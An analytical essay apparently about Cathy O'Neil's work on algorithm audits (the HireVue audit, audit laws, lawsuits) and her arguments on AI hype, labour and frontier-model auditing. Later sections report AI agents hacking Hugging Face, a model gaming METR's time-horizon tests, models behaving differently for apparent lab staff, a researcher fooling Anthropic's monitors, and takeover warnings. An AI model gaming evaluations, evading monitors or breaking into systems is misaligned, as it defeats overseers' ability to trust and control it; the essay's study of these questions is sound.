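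Each of the most serious concerns becomes a dial in the system's cockpit, with a "redline" such as the largest acceptable difference between groups. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), O'Neil (2023) imagined a hiring tool that scores applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, their shares of each tier or their chances of an interview. These comparisons can give different results. For example, if men's scores are more spread out, women may have the same average score but still be scarce in the top tier.

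O'Neil wants to track many metrics because people learn to game a single one, as she saw banks do with value at risk. An employer whose only target is the interview rate could interview women it doesn't intend to hire, but tracking job offers as well would reveal this.

Extra dials also cause false alarms. If a system has 20 independent dials and each crosses its redline by chance 5% of the time, at least one will do so in 64% of checks. O'Neil's advice to put life-and-death dials first helps, but someone still has to decide which alarms justify switching a system off.

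### The HireVue audit

Outsiders can see little of what ORCAA has found with these methods. Non-disclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports in the industry, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). In AlgorithmWatch's interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said that ORCAA had so far produced public documentation for only one client, Rentlogic. She also said that her clients "tend to have really good and thoughtful algorithms", and that the companies with the most destructive ones would never hire her. So even a complete set of ORCAA's reports would probably make scoring systems look better than they are.

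A legal duty to test can reach companies that would not volunteer. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that US lenders have run fairness programmes for decades because of fair-lending law. They add that remarkably little is known about how these programmes work in practice, so a duty to test does not by itself inform the public.

ORCAA's best-known audit that outsiders can read concerns HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants through recorded video interviews and games. ORCAA examined one use of the software, screening early-career applicants. The software scored them in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

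ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little to analyse, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring those answers automatically, and the gap closed. This made the process more uniform, but it doesn't show whether the affected candidates got more interviews.

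ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It tested whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, while meeting fair-hiring standards. This test did not show that high scorers were better at the job. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own statement that it had made the promised fixes.

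In a January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion and called the audited case "representative", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of caring more about good publicity than honest self-examination, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the audit and said he was proud of the result.

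HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. She said this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Critics also objected that the auditors had not examined the software's code or training data, and Zuloaga replied that HireVue had not limited their access. O'Neil said she could not comment. Appel, speaking for ORCAA, blamed how companies publish audits on the lack of legal standards.

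HireVue's use of "representative" was misleading, since ORCAA had specifically warned against that reading. But ORCAA made it easier to mislead people by writing the reassuring sentence and by ending its report with praise for HireVue for volunteering, which it called evidence that the company cared about fairness. This resembles O'Neil's account of the AAA ratings, in which a favourable grade reaches more people than its qualifications do.

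### Checking the auditors

O'Neil's answer to who audits the auditors is to publish methods and code. That would have done little in the HireVue dispute, which was mostly about how narrow the audit was and how HireVue advertised it.

O'Neil has admitted that the conflict of interest is hard to remove, partly because the client pays. One of her solutions was to sell audits to the employers that use hiring software instead of to the companies that make it, since the employers could be liable for discrimination. Few employers were interested, she told AlgorithmWatch, because they didn't believe they would be held liable.

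Appel suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. This goes further than O'Neil's proposal, which would publish the methods but let the results stay private. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want the government to require audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under official oversight. Their plan deals more directly with cheap, flattering audits, because an overseer could discipline the auditor as well as the company.

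### What O'Neil asks of government

In her OECD note, O'Neil advises governments to name the harms they want to prevent, choose a measure for each and set rules for reporting. She says the rules should specify who may carry out audits and how often, what result is acceptable, and what happens to a company that fails. She told AlgorithmWatch that lawmakers should also define, for example, what it means for a hiring algorithm not to be racist.

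O'Neil takes as her model a settlement between the US Department of Justice and Meta over housing advertisements. Meta must compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually see it. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 35% women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The settlement limits such gaps by sex and race and tightens the limits over time, and an independent monitor checks the figures. The measure stayed in use after the lawsuit ended, unlike in the payday-loan case.

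New York City's law on hiring tools requires an annual bias audit but largely lets employers decide whether their software needs one. Researchers who checked 391 employers in the law's first year found posted audits from only 18.

O'Neil said in July 2026 that Illinois had passed a law that week requiring audits, and that Connecticut had recently passed one too. She was unsure whether the Illinois law covered all algorithms or only AI systems. A law limited to AI could miss tools like those in her own cases, such as a sentencing score calculated by adding up answers to a questionnaire. She also did not say what measures, limits or penalties the two laws contain, and by the standards of her OECD note, these determine whether an audit law works.

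### OCEAN's lawsuits

O'Neil now expects lawsuits to bring results faster than legislation, partly because companies cannot lobby a jury. People have filed hundreds of suits over harm from social media, AI and games, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technology Design on Trial*. OCEAN helps some of the lawyers in these suits. O'Neil has given evidence in one suit against an education company accused of taking pupils' data and scoring them without their parents' permission.

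OCEAN has also worked with Meetali Jain, a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), represents families in suits against the chatbot company Character AI. One client, Megan Garcia, told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had groomed and sexually exploited her son. O'Neil has not said which of the families' suits OCEAN is helping with.

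In such cases, the company can argue that the child would have come to harm anyway. OCEAN's method of looking for the same pattern across a whole group will be hard to apply. Unhappy teenagers may turn to chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and distress would not show which came first. The evidence would be stronger if distress rose after children started using the chatbot, and rose less among similar children who used it little.

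Some companies defend chatbots as a way for anxious teenagers to practise making friends. O'Neil told the podcast that this claim would fail "when I get my hands on that data". She may be right, but the other side's lawyers can easily challenge an expert who announces a finding before seeing the records.

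## Her arguments about AI hype and frontier models

O'Neil based her case against scoring systems on examples of people they had already harmed. Her arguments about chatbots, AI agents and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) rely instead on thought experiments, news reports and predictions. By December 2026, events had begun to test some of those predictions.

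### Automation of digital work

In July 2026 Jon Krohn, host of the Super Data Science Podcast, asked O'Neil whether AI would soon match human experts at anything a remote worker can do. She said this went far beyond what she found plausible. She thought no one would choose a restaurant because an AI had given it a glowing review. An AI might make her mouth water by imitating real reviewers, she said, but it wouldn't know what it was talking about. She also found AI writing bland, because models smooth out what people have said online, and some online text now comes from AI too.

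The example works because a restaurant review is testimony. It is only worth reading if the reviewer ate the meal, and a reader can't check that from the text. But much digital work can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. For example, a customer can run a program, and a computer can check a proof.

Some of AI's most impressive results of 2026 are of this kind. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's AI, Claude. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof the next day.

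Even so, a person chose and guided each of these projects. Anthropic has some of the best models and strong reasons to use them, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list in which Claude is "leading" only 26% of the company's AI development tasks. O'Neil told Krohn that AI would replace some digital work but not all of it, which was still true in December. However, her restaurant example gives no reason to expect AI's share of that work to stop growing, because it does not apply to work that others can check.

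### Degraded workers

O'Neil expects AI to degrade workers more than it replaces them. She takes the idea from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a neo-Marxist study of work that she would like to rewrite for the age of AI. Braverman drew on the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who studied factory labour. As O'Neil tells it, a skilled metalworker once knew which blade a sheet needed and how to turn the metal while cutting. Taylor's followers watched such workers, wrote down what they knew and gave it to managers, who built it into machines. The company could then pay someone less to feed in the sheets. Production became more efficient, but the worker lost bargaining power.

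O'Neil sees the same thing happening to truck drivers and now to office staff. She loaded trucks in high school and remembers drivers as independent "cowboys", who she says now work under surveillance systems. Krohn gave the office example of Meta's plan to record its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. O'Neil hopes such treatment will at least make office workers side with blue-collar workers. She calls herself "kind of a techno optimist" and considers how companies treat people a political choice.

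In Braverman's pattern, a lower-paid worker operates the machine, but if AI needs no operator, the employer can cut the job altogether. There is some evidence of both in software. Krohn said AI coding tools had wiped out much of the technical advantage he had built up over 20 years, which fits O'Neil's account. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes a GitHub engineer who, backed by a team, drove most of the work of rebuilding a large program in about three and a half months. The engineer estimated that this would once have taken a team a year or two. The job required no less skill, but the company needed less labour to do it.

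O'Neil told Krohn in an interview that AI had already replaced customer service representatives, and that companies got away with it because callers were desperate. This is hard to reconcile with her later statement in the same interview that "we're not really being replaced by AI". The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Most of the jobs therefore still exist, and the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times.

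Revelio also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This partly supports O'Neil, although these workers lost income by changing jobs, not because their old jobs became simpler. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that does not prove chatbots caused it.

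### Chatbots as friends

O'Neil's third claim in the interview was that chatbots are bad substitutes for friends in childhood. She thinks social media made teenagers anxious by exposing them to constant shaming, and that the same industry then offered them chatbots as a refuge from judgment. The companies argue that a chatbot lets shy children practise inviting friends over. She replies that children need to do difficult things with real friends at 13 so that those things worry them less at 15.

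O'Neil assumes that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. For some children, it might instead be practice that leads to a real invitation. A study could test this by giving a practice chatbot to a random selection of shy teenagers, then counting how often those with and without it saw friends over the following year. O'Neil does not have data of that kind, so her claim rests on a plausible view of how children grow up.

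### The threat to the internet

In September 2026 people were arguing publicly about whether AI could wipe out humanity. A researcher had just left Anthropic over that fear, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down. On 14 September, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) called the press's obsession with doomsday a distraction from a deadlier problem, the collapse of regulators meant to protect the public. O'Neil's essay *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, published on 16 September, also rejects the extinction scenarios but predicts a different disaster.

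As O'Neil describes them, these scenarios begin with people growing comfortable with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. People let the agents run finances, power grids and weapons, and everything works smoothly until the agents decide to kill everyone or a criminal programs them to. O'Neil doubts that people will grow that comfortable. Real agents scheme, make silly mistakes and sometimes break into systems to reach a goal, so she thinks people won't trust them with anything vital. She cites protests against data centres as a sign that the public already distrusts AI.

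Her own work gives a strong reason to doubt this. School districts and courts gave power to scoring systems without properly testing them, and the people being scored could not opt out even if they distrusted the systems. Two days after the essay, she complained that Mastercard had joined Visa in letting AI agents shop for customers, which already gives the agents a little financial control. A takeover could also begin without anyone's consent, because an agent that can break into a bank for a criminal could use the same skill to pursue a goal nobody gave it.

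O'Neil also replies that agents are digital and "don't have fists". But an agent with stolen money could pay people to use physical force, and one inside a power grid could do harm without it. Her point is therefore reassuring only if agents can't reach vital systems, and she does expect those systems to disconnect.

The danger she takes seriously is crime. She imagines gangs in China, North Korea, Russia and India using large numbers of AI agents to attack regional banks, faking customers' voices and emptying accounts at scale. She predicts that within two years, "maybe less!", banks will have left the internet and customers will have to withdraw cash in person. She guesses that power grids will disconnect too, and thinks people might be better off in the long run.

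Anyone can check the bank prediction in September 2028. Early evidence supports the first part, since by mid-October she had shared a Wall Street Journal report of AI attacks on banks. But a bank that goes offline loses card payments and online transfers, and it could first try less disruptive defences, such as delaying large transfers, lowering daily limits or asking customers to approve unusual payments at a branch. Attacks could get much worse before a bank's least damaging response was to go completely offline.

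She made a related argument in *AI Kill Switches Won't Be Enough*, a blog post of 18 September. A kill switch lets a company or government shut down an AI system that is out of control. O'Neil pointed out that switches on American companies' models would not stop foreign criminals running their own agents. She wanted to keep agents out of the financial system altogether and to prosecute individuals who cause large-scale harm with AI, though she conceded that foreign gangs would be hard to prosecute. Prosecution suits cases where a thief programs an agent to steal, but it is harder to apply when an agent breaks in on its own initiative, because serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness.

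In the same post, O'Neil wrote that AI is good at mathematics and "really really good at hacking into systems". This weakens her case against automation, because finding a flaw in a bank's software is skilled digital work. Her praise is consistent with her low opinion of AI emails, since a model can write dull prose and still find such a flaw.

O'Neil's warning has also changed. In her 2023 Senate statement, she wrote that AI systems were already making mistakes in high-stakes decisions. In 2026 she still cites present harms, in this case hacks, but she also predicts that banks will abandon the internet. Like the extinction scenarios, this is a forecast about a whole society. The disaster she predicts is more limited than extinction and has a deadline, so events can prove her wrong sooner.

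### Why she thinks frontier models cannot be audited

O'Neil's essay *Frontier AI Cannot Be Audited* dates from about mid-October 2026, judging by its place between her weekly podcast posts. She gives two reasons for the claim in its title.

An audit like ORCAA's has to cover a narrow use, so that the auditor knows who could be hurt and how. But people use the same frontier model to screen job applicants, cheat on homework, deceive a bank or hack a website. Suppose the Ethical Matrix for one hiring tool has five groups of people and six concerns, making 30 boxes to consider. A model with a thousand such uses would need 30,000 boxes, and people would keep inventing new uses. O'Neil accepts that someone could still monitor one use, such as AI attacks on a credit union.

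Her second reason is that agents act unpredictably. An auditor can test a car-insurance model by running thousands of customers' data through it and comparing their scores, but agents choose their own steps and work in teams. O'Neil cites the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She argues that nobody can honestly claim to have audited a swarm if its behavior can't be predicted.

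She expects companies to claim it anyway, based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). She compares this to the Dutch boy with his finger in the dike. Someone finds that a model gives advice on suicide, so testers build a benchmark to check that it refuses. Then a user asks the same thing "for a friend", and the testers build another. The model passes, but thousands of undiscovered holes remain. O'Neil adds that companies don't have to report new holes. This is a little overstated, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, though many of the holes she has in mind would not qualify.

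Arithmetic supports her argument. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and criminals will look for cases unlike the ones tested.

Testing for unknown software flaws is possible but expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one testing company was asked for a harder hacking benchmark that used flaws nobody had published. Its chief executive said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

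Models can also undermine the tests. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone on software tasks. The model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work. METR's estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and it dismissed that range as meaningless. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who appears to be asking. They tended to answer supposed AI-lab employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

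### Auditing the company instead

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published months before O'Neil's essay, is the fullest answer to her position. It proposes auditing the developer as well as the model. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff, verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

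This avoids much of O'Neil's first objection. Suppose a company says it monitors every agent its staff use. An auditor can look for agents the monitoring misses without listing everything people might do with the model. Like O'Neil, Brundage and colleagues also want separate assessments of particular high-risk uses.

To deal with unpredictability, they propose stating how much confidence an audit deserves and when it expires. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more confidential access and less reliance on a company's word. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions changed, for example after a major update.

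Much of the remaining dispute is about what passing an audit means. O'Neil says it "should mean the product is safe". Brundage and colleagues take it to mean that a company's claims and practices held up to a stated level of scrutiny. Their definition is easier to meet, but the public may not notice the difference. HireVue advertised ORCAA's narrow finding as if it covered more than it did, and an AI company could do the same.

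Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, and these organisations would gain if governments adopted the plan. O'Neil's firm sells audits of single uses, and in her essay she dismisses a rival kind. Brundage and colleagues at least propose remedies for the problem she saw in the AAA ratings, such as rules against shopping for a friendly auditor, new ways of paying for audits and an official body to discipline auditors.

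Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing system like one proposed in Massachusetts. Auditors placed inside companies, as Amodei has suggested, might also grow too friendly with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture".

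### What METR's reviews could establish

METR's work shows what outsiders can already do. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The report covered hidden problems as well as known ones, and one of its main claims was that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

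In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

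The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not independently establish how the models behaved. They described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive confidential data. This greater access let METR dispute a more specific claim. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

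Outsiders can also test safeguards directly. METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to beat the monitors.

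After the Hugging Face incident, METR reconstructed much of what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had to use AI to read the transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and worried about whether its output was truthful. An unpredictable swarm can thus leave evidence for outsiders to examine, though this does not help them predict what the next swarm will do.

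O'Neil and METR agree on more than her title suggests, since neither accepts passing a set of tests as proof that a model is safe. O'Neil sees partial checks as false reassurance, but METR's reviews show that they can still expose weak arguments and weak monitoring. Such checks are useful as long as nobody presents them as certifying that a model is safe.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, sees much greater danger than O'Neil does. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. METR's reassurance about the July models does not contradict him, because it depended mostly on limits to their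 abilities that may not last three years.

O'Neil would recognise the mechanism, having watched traders game value at risk. She says agents break into systems because they have a goal and have found that breaking in achieves it. She expects people to see that agents are untrustworthy and keep them away from anything vital, while Christiano thinks AI could take control anyway. Keeping agents out of banks and power grids, as she proposes, would protect people's savings and also make a takeover harder.
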